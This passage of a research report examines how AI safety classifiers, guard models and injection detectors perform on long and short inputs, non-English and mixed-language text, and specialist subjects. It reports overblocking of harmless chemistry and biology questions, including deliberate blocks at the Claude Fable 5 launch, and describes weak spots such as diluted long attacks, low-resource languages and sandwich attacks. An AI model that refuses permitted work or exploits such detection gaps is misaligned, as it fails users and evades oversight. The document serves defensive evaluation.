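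These false alarms often come from single words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that several existing probes flagged exchanges that were harmless overall because the probes reacted strongly to technical terms associated with danger. A method that looks for evidence across a whole segment of text did not flag the same exchanges.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses a similar compromise. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. One stray word affects a window's average less than it would affect a plain maximum, and a harmful sentence can fill a window however long the document is. This brought both error rates on long inputs down to a few percent. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs did about as well. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17%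 of ordinary long prompts, but cost 22 times as much to train.

Other studies also find that the way a probe combines its scores matters, though the best choice depends on the task. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) examined probes that detect hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a language model. For one model, taking the maximum score beat taking the average by 8.1 points of AUROC when answers could be up to 256 tokens long, and by 12.1 points when they could be up to 1,024. The compliance detector by Sadhu and colleagues worked best when it read only the last token's activations. On texts of at most 512 tokens, this gave an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the maximum and 0.85 for the average. The last token can draw on the whole text through attention, which may explain this result. But guard models also classify text from the last token, so reading only that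 token is unlikely to prevent dilution in a very long document.

### Checking long inputs in pieces

Chunked detection can improve guard models' performance on long inputs. The system cuts the input into chunks of, say, 256 words, runs the classifier on each one, and flags the whole input if it flags any chunk. A harmful passage then makes up a much larger share of the text the classifier processes at once. On inputs of 32,768 words, chunked detection raised the average F1 of the six guard models from 40% to 78%.

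The price is more false positives, for the same reason as with maxima. If the classifier flags a share f of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, the share of harmless inputs with N chunks that it flags is:

false positive rate for the whole input = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.5% per chunk flags about 47% of harmless inputs that are 128 chunks long. To keep the false positive rate for whole inputs at 1%, it could flag only about one harmless chunk in 12,700.

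Chen and colleagues measured an increase of this size with chunks of 256 words. The average false positive rate was 14.2% for inputs that fit in one chunk and 45.4% for inputs of 128 chunks. If errors were independent, each added chunk would have about a 0.36% chance of causing a false alarm. The added chunks contained only Wikipedia text that guard models had already screened, so ordinary documents could well produce more false alarms. At the longest length, the rate was 75.5% with 64-word chunks and 34.9% with 512-word chunks.

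In practice, errors within a document are correlated. A classifier that wrongly flags one page of a toxicology textbook will probably flag other pages too. For the same error rate per chunk, this correlation means fewer documents are wrongly flagged, but people who work with certain subjects get repeated false alarms. Chunking can also miss a harmful request if a boundary cuts it in two, or if it is spread so thinly over the document that every chunk looks harmless.

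The team's best version chooses the chunk size according to the length of the input and skips chunking where it doesn't help. Across all lengths, it raised average F1 from 65% to 82% and the false positive rate from 17% to 29%, and on the longest inputs it processed almost three times as much text. The F1 gain overstates the benefit in ordinary traffic, where a far smaller share of inputs is harmful than the 58% in the test. Chunking brought little or no average gain across the team's five benchmarks for PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen, which were already fairly robust.

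An alternative that uses less compute than chunking is to sharpen the focus of the attention heads that find harmful passages, without splitting the input. This raised F1 to 76%, but it also raised the false positive rate to 22%. It only works if the company can modify the guard model's internals, whereas chunking works with any classifier.

The same tradeoff appears in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on long papers, résumés, email threads and code reviews. Two missed every injection, and two others flagged every harmless document. Splitting the documents into smaller segments reduced misses but produced many more false alarms, and no detector balanced the two well at any segment size.

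Chunking is more attractive when a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In a cascade, a false alarm on a chunk triggers one more call to a larger model, which the user may never notice.

### Very short inputs

The inputs that studies call "short" are rarely very short. The short attacks in the Gemini study could be up to 10,000 tokens long, and the shortest inputs in *LongGuard* had 256 words. The benchmarks that supplied *LongGuard*'s samples contain shorter prompts, averaging 8 to 182 words depending on the benchmark. But the benchmarks also differ in subject, style and difficulty, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of length.

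Very short prompts may be hard for classifiers because they can lack the context that would settle their meaning. "How do I kill it?" could be about a weed, a frozen computer program or the neighbor's dog. But a harmful request can also be clear in six words, with no filler to dilute it.

The closest measured evidence concerns false positives from prompt-injection detectors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on messages that software tools return to AI agents. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to the two-word message "Password updated." It flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs from simulated applications, compared with 9.4% of ordinary passages of 80 to 220 words. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the tool outputs and 0.5% of web pages.

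However, the tool outputs' short length may not be causing the false positives. Tool outputs are also full of field names and punctuation, and removing the field names from a related set of outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. Several other detectors, including both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, flagged almost none of the tool outputs, so the problem is avoidable.

In a Hugging Face forum thread, *I trained a Prompt Injection Classifier Using a 14M Parameter Discriminator*, a user informally tested a tiny injection detector. The user reported that harmless one-line instructions, such as one to ignore the previous draft of a schedule, scored close to 1. The user also moved one attack sentence to different positions in an input of about 183 tokens. It scored 0.674 at the beginning, 0.011 in the middle and 0.147 at the end, so a threshold of 0.5 would have caught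 it only at the beginning. The test used a handful of handwritten examples on one small model, but the results suggest that position can matter in quite short texts too.

Researchers have studied short texts much more carefully for detectors of AI-written text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three such detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens. Detectors of this type average a statistic over all tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more by chance. If a threshold flags 5% of human-written texts at length n₀, and the typical score stays the same at every length, the share it flags at length n is:

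false positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(1.645 × √(n/n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula predicts that a threshold set on 200-token texts will flag 36% of 10-token human texts. The measured rate for a detector called Binoculars was 29.4%.

A detector based on log-likelihood, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, showed the opposite pattern. Its false positive rate at 10 tokens was only 1.0%, because short texts look less predictable and therefore more human. So a fixed threshold can be far too strict or far too lenient on short text, depending on the detector.

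Janga and Zhan kept the average false positive rate at 5% at every length by setting a separate threshold for each. Detection was still worse on short texts, which contain less evidence of whether AI wrote them. Binoculars caught 59% of AI-written passages at 200 tokens and 11% at 10 tokens. The log-likelihood detector caught 3.7% at 10 tokens, less than the share of human texts it flagged.

They therefore suggest that a detector should give no verdict at lengths where it catches too little. This is harder for safety classifiers because the system must either answer the user or not, though it could send very short prompts to a more capable classifier.

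*Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut the same essays from about 300 words to as few as 50 to control for content, and every detector got worse. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), human texts that the detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it correctly passed.

It's doubtful how much of this applies to safety classifiers, because signs of AI authorship are faint and build up over many words, while harmful intent may be obvious from one sentence. Judging whether a review is positive or negative is arguably a closer comparison, because it also depends on meaning. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025) found that language models did this about equally well on reviews of under 50 words and on longer ones, although their results on negative reviews varied more when the text was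 short. Safety classifiers may therefore have only modest problems with short prompts, but confirming this would require testing them.

A test of classifiers on long and short inputs needs harmful and harmless examples of similar length, or a classifier can score well by using length as a clue. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found this problem in the standard test for these probes, where harmful examples come at typical points in a conversation and are longer because the injection adds text. A simple model given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, almost as good as real probes.

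When the researchers compared each attack with the same point in the same conversation without the injection, the simple model's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The real probes still ranked most attacks above the harmless versions, but at their default threshold they flagged a median of 80% of those harmless versions. Retraining on such matched pairs and on harmless text formatted like an attack cut the median to 17%.

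## Do classifiers work as well outside English?

Most safety classifiers do worse outside English. The loss is usually small in languages with plenty of training data, such as German and Spanish, and large in languages such as Swahili and Tamil. But guard models trained on a language can do almost as well in it as in English. Translated test sets make some gaps look larger than they are and others smaller.

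### Guard models tested by language

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guard models in 17 languages. They compared three versions with eight other classifiers on four benchmarks, each of which has an English and a multilingual version. All 11 classifiers had a lower F1 on the multilingual version of every benchmark. The table shows results for six classifiers on two of the benchmarks.

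| Classifier | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual | XSafety, English | XSafety, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 |
| MD Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 69.0 | 17.2 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 61.2 | 26.0 |
| Google's moderation service | 83.1 | 80.9 | 50.4 | 41.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 82.6 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 60.8 | 25.7 |

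The multilingual prompts are translations of the English ones, so the share of harmful prompts should be about the same and the F1 scores comparable. How much F1 drops outside English depends heavily on the classifier and the benchmark. On MultiJail, Llama Guard 3 lost less than 2 points and MD Judge lost 53. PolyGuard lost 7 points on MultiJail, which includes Swahili and Javanese, but 37 on XSafety. That difference is probably due more to the benchmarks than to the languages.

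Kumar and colleagues also measured recall on separate datasets of toxic text. DuoGuard caught 93.7% of the English texts and 74.2% of the Portuguese ones, but only 9.3% of the Thai tweets and 0.7% of the Ukrainian texts. Another classifier, Aegis-Defensive, caught more than 60% of the texts in both Thai and Ukrainian, so these texts weren't impossible to classify.

False positives can rise outside English too. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) tested five classifiers on four datasets covering 18 languages in total. The performance of all five varied a lot between languages. The smaller of two Granite Guardian models did relatively well, but it flagged "What would be a good way to make a train crash?" in English and passed it in Bengali, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. On the one dataset that included harmless prompts, both Granite Guardian models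 wrongly flagged many of them, an error that recall does not measure. Their accuracy on harmless prompts lagged furthest behind their accuracy on harmful ones in languages such as Swahili, Thai and Hindi.

The most detailed test on African languages is *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026). It starts from questions that experts in six African countries wrote to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and other language models wrote one conversation that follows the policy and one that breaks it. The team used Google Translate to produce versions in ten African languages. The final test set has 2,449 examples in English and 2,307 across the other languages, ranging from 39 in Nyanja to 435 in Swahili. The table shows F1 for six of the eight guard models.

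| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

PolyGuard's performance looks stable across languages, but stability is of little use when performance is poor in all of them. For comparison, a classifier that flagged everything would score about 67 if half of the conversations broke the policy.

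Classifier performance depends on the language of the policy as well as the language of the conversation. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost another 30 points when the policy was also in an African language, while DynaGuard improved. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test by Mozilla.ai, isolated this effect with 30 questions about asylum, each asked in English and Farsi. Three language models answered them, and three guardrails scored each answer twice, once against an English policy and once against its Farsi translation.

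The scores should have matched, but the guardrail Glider changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 of the 180 answers. A guardrail based on GPT-5-nano reversed its verdict on about 15% of the answers. FlowJudge changed its score by two points for only three answers, perhaps because it gave high scores to nearly everything. It rated one model's Farsi answers 1.18 points higher than a Farsi-speaking annotator did, compared with 0.43 points for the English answers. This evidence covers only one pair of languages and one annotator.

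Some guard models work almost equally well in English and the other languages tested. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026), trained on English and ten Indic languages, had an F1 of 0.891 on English prompts and an average of 0.879 on the others. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard model in 13 language settings. GPT-5 extracted rules from local AI regulations, and generative AI models used them to write test requests directly in each language. On the harder of two sets of ordinary requests, the guard model's F1 was 0.92 in English and between 0.88 and 0.93 elsewhere. However, its training and test data came from the same rules and templates, and none of the languages is as short of training data as Swahili. *BabelSafe* also tested 11 existing guardrails but pooled their results across languages. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught only 4% of the harmful requests in the harder set,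 and the pooled figure doesn't show whether it did better in English.

### English thresholds in other languages

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a threshold set in English is used in other languages in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They tested 25 "decision models", language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. The tests covered 14 languages and seven kinds of task, including content safety.

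For each model, the team found the confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were correct in English, then applied that threshold to translations of the same questions. The table shows averages over all models and tasks, with changes from English in percentage points.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
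| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

Accuracy fell about twice as much as confidence, so the models became overconfident. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%. The mismatch was worse for content safety, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average and confidence by only 1.3.

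Setting a separate threshold for each language mostly restores the accuracy. Du and colleagues got it back to 94.7% with 200 labeled examples per language. But the models' confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so stricter thresholds rejected many right answers. At 95% accuracy, the models could accept 85% of their answers in English but only 60% in Tamil. A company that used such a model as a first filter would have to send a far larger share of Tamil requests than of English ones to a second check.

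### Some models are least safe in English

Other studies measure whether AI models themselves, rather than separate classifiers, refuse harmful requests in different languages. These studies still test the usual explanation for language gaps, that safeguards weaken as training data gets scarcer.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent the 315 MultiJail prompts to 16 models in ten languages. They ran most models at four levels of output randomness, for 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe.

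A raw failure rate can't show whether the model, the prompt or the language is responsible. The team therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the students are model configurations and a correct answer is a safe response:

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

The function σ again maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The other symbols are:

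- θⱼ, the overall robustness of configuration j, and δⱼL, how much that robustness changes in language L
- βᵢ, the difficulty of prompt i in English
- γL, the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt
- τᵢL, the extra difficulty of prompt i in language L
- αᵢ, how sharply prompt i separates robust configurations from weak ones

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose a configuration has a robustness of 2, a prompt has a difficulty of 1, and α is 1 (these numbers are invented). The chance of a safe response in English is then σ(1), or 73%. If another language also has a δ of 0 but adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt and a further 1 to this one, the chance falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%.

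The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ, because a language that makes every prompt harder looks the same as one in which every prompt has its own gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held τ close to zero for them. They also pushed τ toward small values for the other prompts. Including the prompt-specific gaps, τ, raised the model's AUROC from 0.888 to 0.940 on responses not used to fit it.

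Unexpectedly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok models gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. As expected, many GPT configurations had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok might have seemed safer in rare languages because it didn't understand the question, but an audit found signs of this in only 2.2% of its responses, and correcting for it changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The reversal also appeared on XSafety in 22 of 53 configurations, though not all the same ones. Eight fewer Grok configurations showed it and eight GPT configurations newly did, so the weakest language depends partly on the test set.

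Models therefore don't always refuse less reliably outside English, and any language gap may be shrinking for the best models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tests 14 models in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 both in English and overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. The overall score includes the English prompts, so Gemini's average in the other three languages was about 0.49.

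The pattern of better performance in English is more consistent for classifiers than for model refusals. Du and colleagues tested 25 models, and all of them were less accurate in each of the 13 other languages than in English, averaged across tasks. A company can't substitute refusal results for classifier results, or the reverse, because the protection users get depends on both. A model that refuses least in English may be paired with a classifier that works best in English.

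### How translation creates and hides gaps

Translated test sets let researchers compare languages on the same content, and they are common. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found that 85 of 242 multilingual evaluation datasets, or 35%, were translated from English.

Bad translations can create a gap between a classifier's scores in English and in other languages. Test builders usually copy the label from the English original, even if the translation is no longer harmful. In MultiJail, a request to hot-wire a car became a question about warming up a car in Bengali, and drugging someone's drink became secretly drinking it in Chinese. A classifier that correctly treats the Chinese sentence as safe is scored as having missed a harmful prompt.

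Native speakers checked 945 translations for Zhang and colleagues and found notable problems in 11% of them. The hot-wiring prompt had the largest prompt-specific gaps in the study. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific gaps, so mistranslations distort the results for a few prompts and can't account for the general pattern.

Translation can also affect human labels. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared verdicts on model responses with human labels, using 50 prompts per language. One guard model agreed with the humans on 100% of the Korean responses and 70% of the Swahili ones. But the humans labeled Korean translations of all the responses, so translation errors could explain some of the disagreement on Swahili.

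Wrong labels in the English originals can also distort comparisons between languages. Vajjala points out that MultiJail labels "Who are the people getting married?" as harmful. If a classifier flags that question in English but passes it in Thai, it scores worse in Thai, even though the Thai verdict is the sensible one.

A fluent machine translation can instead hide a gap between English and other languages. Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. They used two benchmarks, one on reading comprehension and one on whether one sentence follows from another. The models scored higher on the machine translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. Reading comprehension scores averaged 98.8% in English, 97.7%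 on the machine translations and 94.1% on the human ones. A likely reason is that language models stay close to the English wording when they translate, which is easier for the tested models.

The team didn't repeat this experiment for content safety, but its safety results fit the same pattern. Accuracy on human-translated toxicity questions fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. Tamil was a harder language than Swahili overall, but accuracy across all safety tasks fell by only 5 points in Tamil, compared with 15 in Swahili. A language model, rather than people, had translated the Tamil toxicity questions.

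Agreement between two translated test sets is weak evidence, because both could share the same bias. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller model had an F1 of 86.1 on both the developers' own multilingual test and an outside benchmark, and treats the match as reassuring, but both tests were translated from English.

Writing prompts directly in each language avoids these problems but makes the languages harder to compare. If a classifier does worse on prompts written in Hindi than on different prompts written in English, the Hindi prompts may be more subtle. Developers need human translations of the same prompts to measure the gap between languages. If they also want to know how well a classifier protects Hindi speakers, they need prompts that Hindi speakers wrote.

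### What causes the real gaps

The best-supported cause of lower accuracy outside English is the data used to train the underlying language model. In the study by Du and colleagues, all eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17, most of them built on Gemma 4, lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Before any fine-tuning for decisions, the original Qwen3.8 already lost 21.4 points in Tamil, compared with 3.9 for the original Gemma 4.

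Fine-tuning can recover part of this loss. Qwen3.8 lost 19.6 points in Tamil when fine-tuned only on English examples. Replacing 2,000 of the 24,000 examples with Tamil ones cut the loss to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 cut it to 11.9. Training on English examples also improved some skills in Tamil, such as math, where accuracy rose from 56% to 84%. Tamil accuracy on toxicity stayed near 50% even with English toxicity examples in the training data.

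Good safety examples in rarer languages are hard to find. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims about a whole multilingual collection often didn't hold for individual languages in it.

Tokenization may also contribute. Tokenizers built mostly from English text tend to split words in other languages into more, smaller pieces. This makes inputs longer and gives the model units that carry less meaning to learn from. The comparison of Qwen3.8 with Gemma 4 can't isolate this effect because the two models may differ in both tokenizer and training data.

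Cultural differences are a more tentative explanation. Native speakers looked at 30 MultiJail prompts that were perfectly translated but still had an unusually large gap, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a request for someone's US Social Security number. Harm can also depend on who is asking. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* gives the example of a chatbot that advises political asylum seekers to contact their home country's embassy, which sounds helpful but could expose them to persecution. A generic policy would probably miss this in any language.

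### Mixed languages and other scripts

People often switch languages within a message, and attackers can do so on purpose. In a "sandwich attack", a harmful question in one language sits between harmless questions in others. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a guardrail that splits a message by language, translates each part into English and classifies the translation. On 100 sandwich prompts in five languages, 50 of them harmful, it correctly classified 83%, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3.

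Translating text before classifying it can also introduce errors. The same guardrail correctly classified 97.2% of 500 English texts but only 70.4% of their translations into 132 languages. Its errors include mistranslations and misclassifications.

Some guard models handle mixed text without this step. Zhao and colleagues tested guardrails on MultiJail and on CSRT, a set of 315 prompts that mix languages. PolyGuard, whose training data includes real multilingual conversations, had an F1 of 0.78 on MultiJail and 0.81 on CSRT. Between the two sets, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.56 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and from 0.80 to 0.63 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

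There is much less evidence on transliterated text, such as Hindi typed in Latin letters. Kumar et al. and Du et al. both include Hindi but don't report separate results for Latin script, so a good Hindi score may be a poor guide to how well a classifier handles messages typed that way.

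## Do classifiers work as well on code and specialist subjects?

Safety classifiers flag far more harmless text in subjects close to the dangers they guard against, such as chemistry and biology, than in other subjects. Some of these false positives are deliberate, because a developer may block a whole subject when it doesn't trust its classifier to pick out the dangerous requests. Many guard models also miss most violations in code.

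### Harmless chemistry questions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), which introduced the company's first generation of these classifiers. To build them, the team writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each kind, and the team fine-tunes classifiers on them. The classifiers in this test covered only chemical weapons, so false positives were most likely in harmless chemistry.

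| Harmless input | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| 1,000 chatbot queries about chemistry | 3.4% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The first two figures leave out requests that the model refused on its own. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, many at school and college level, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The classifiers blocked more than a quarter of the GPQA chemistry questions, about 17 times the rate for MMLU.

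Few people ask a chatbot about graduate-level chemistry, so such questions have almost no weight in the figure for ordinary conversations.

The team's choice of thresholds probably contributed. The team set them to limit false positives on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and neither dataset focuses on advanced chemistry. The training data may have had a similar gap, since the published list of harmless chemistry topics includes cooking, cosmetics and high-school lab procedures but little at graduate level.

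Another explanation, from Sharma and colleagues, is that the classifier may lack the expertise to judge complex technical text. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on both sets of exam questions at equal robustness to attacks. However, they made this comparison at a robustness of 20%, while the full system refused more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts. It's therefore unclear how much a larger classifier would help at the strict settings a developer would use.

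### Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

This problem appeared much more broadly when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

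In its launch post, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions and that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back for now. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune (2026) that the classifiers would block some harmless requests at first.

Independent testers soon found that the fallbacks were concentrated in a few subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded them in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because benchmarks contain more science than ordinary conversations do and Anthropic counted sessions rather than tasks.

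*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 twice. One set of scores included the answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The second method lowered Fable 5's score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions in Fable 5's place, so at least that share must have gone to it.

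The first GPQA score also shows that a fallback can make little difference to users who only want the answer, because Opus 4.8 answered most of the diverted questions correctly. But customers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on. On Agents' Last Exam, a harder benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, although those tasks may also have been more difficult.

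A small unsigned test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, compared subjects directly. It gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and asked for only the letter of the right answer.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 |
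| College chemistry | 9 |
| Virology | 11 |
| High-school biology | 15 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable 5's classifiers. One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes. The overall rate of 36% depends entirely on the choice of subjects, so it isn't informative. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between virology and high-school biology could be due to chance, but the gap between biology and mathematics is far too large for that.

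These results may go out of date, because Anthropic can adjust a classifier without changing the model. When Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the question triggered a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, days after the launch, the same question got a normal answer.

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not give a figure for the increase.

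On August 7, Anthropic explained why it had chosen to block almost all biology queries at launch rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. It argued that dangerous and useful biology overlap. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, for instance, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone developing a weapon could present the work as ordinary research.

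The update announced that day cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The team had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for feedback on it and retrained the classifier. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results or study for a biology class. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

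### Intended blocks and mistakes

Anthropic's defense raises the question of what counts as an error. A question about giraffes is harmless, so blocking it is a false positive in the ordinary sense. But if the policy is to block all biology, the classifier that blocks this question has worked as intended. For a given subject, the false positive rate has two parts:

false positive rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

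Here s is the share of harmless inputs that the policy requires the classifier to block, a is the share of those inputs that the classifier flags, and b is the share of the other harmless inputs that it flags. The first part comes from the policy and the second from classifier errors. Retraining can reduce b, but only a change of policy can reduce s.

An overall false positive rate doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are concentrated in one subject. Suppose 4% of harmless requests are about biology. A classifier that blocks all biology requests and nothing else has a false positive rate of 4%, and so does one that flags 4% of harmless requests at random. Broken down by subject, the first classifier's rate is 100% for biology and 0% elsewhere, while the second's is 4% for every subject.

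Even results by subject can be misleading if readers don't know the policy being enforced. Under the launch policy, the classifier was right to block the 15 high-school biology questions in the seconds0 test, and it was surprising that four virology questions got through. Since August, Anthropic has intended to allow educational questions, so the same 15 blocks would now be mistakes.

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls this gray area the safety margin. Anthropic has chosen to accept a certain number of these blocks, though any one of them may look like a mistake. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

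In its August post, Anthropic defines a "false positive" as a classifier flagging content outside its scope, but also uses the term for the biology requests it had deliberately blocked. The 85% reduction came from both a narrower policy and a classifier that had become better at fine distinctions, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed.

The distinction between deliberate and accidental overblocking matters mainly for deciding what to fix and for judging whether a classifier does what its developer claims. It may not matter to a student who can't get an answer. A company could also use it as an excuse, by describing almost any overblocking as deliberate after the fact, but Anthropic announced its broad biology policy on the day of the launch.

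Later evidence suggests both kinds of false positive persisted. The bioinformatics company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, in 10,552 runs on its biology benchmarks. On one benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. It almost always refused tasks on pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity, which fits Anthropic's policy. But it also refused many human genome tasks with a less obvious link to weapons, such as how genetic variants affect a patient's response to drugs. It never refused tasks about zebrafish, mice and other model organisms.

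The refusal rate also depended on the software that passed the tasks to the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when LatchBio used a program called Pi and 16.8% when it used Anthropic's Claude Code. This difference seems unintended, since a policy on biology shouldn't depend on which program sends the question. With Opus 5, Claude Code usually led to more refusals than Pi.

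LatchBio counted all refusals, and some may have come from the model instead of a classifier. In its biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests an input classifier. In the other tests, most came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. A test that uses only single questions would miss these interruptions.

### Guard models on code, finance and law

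The Fable 5 tests mostly concern false positives. The broadest comparison of misses by subject is GuardSet-X, a benchmark that Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first released as *POLY-GUARD* (unrelated to the multilingual guard model PolyGuard). The team extracted over 1,000 safety rules from more than 150 policy documents, including platform rules, government regulations and industry standards. Language models with few safeguards wrote examples that break each rule. The team then had these examples rewritten into harmless ones on the same topic, so a classifier can't succeed by recognizing the topic alone.

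The table shows recall for six of the 19 guard models and moderation services tested, and the average for all 19.

| Guard model | Social media messages | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 84.4% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 77.1% | 63.8% | 65.2% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| LLM Guard | 78.1% | 75.6% | 55.7% | 51.7% | 33.1% | 90.2% |
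| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49.4% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 69.8% |
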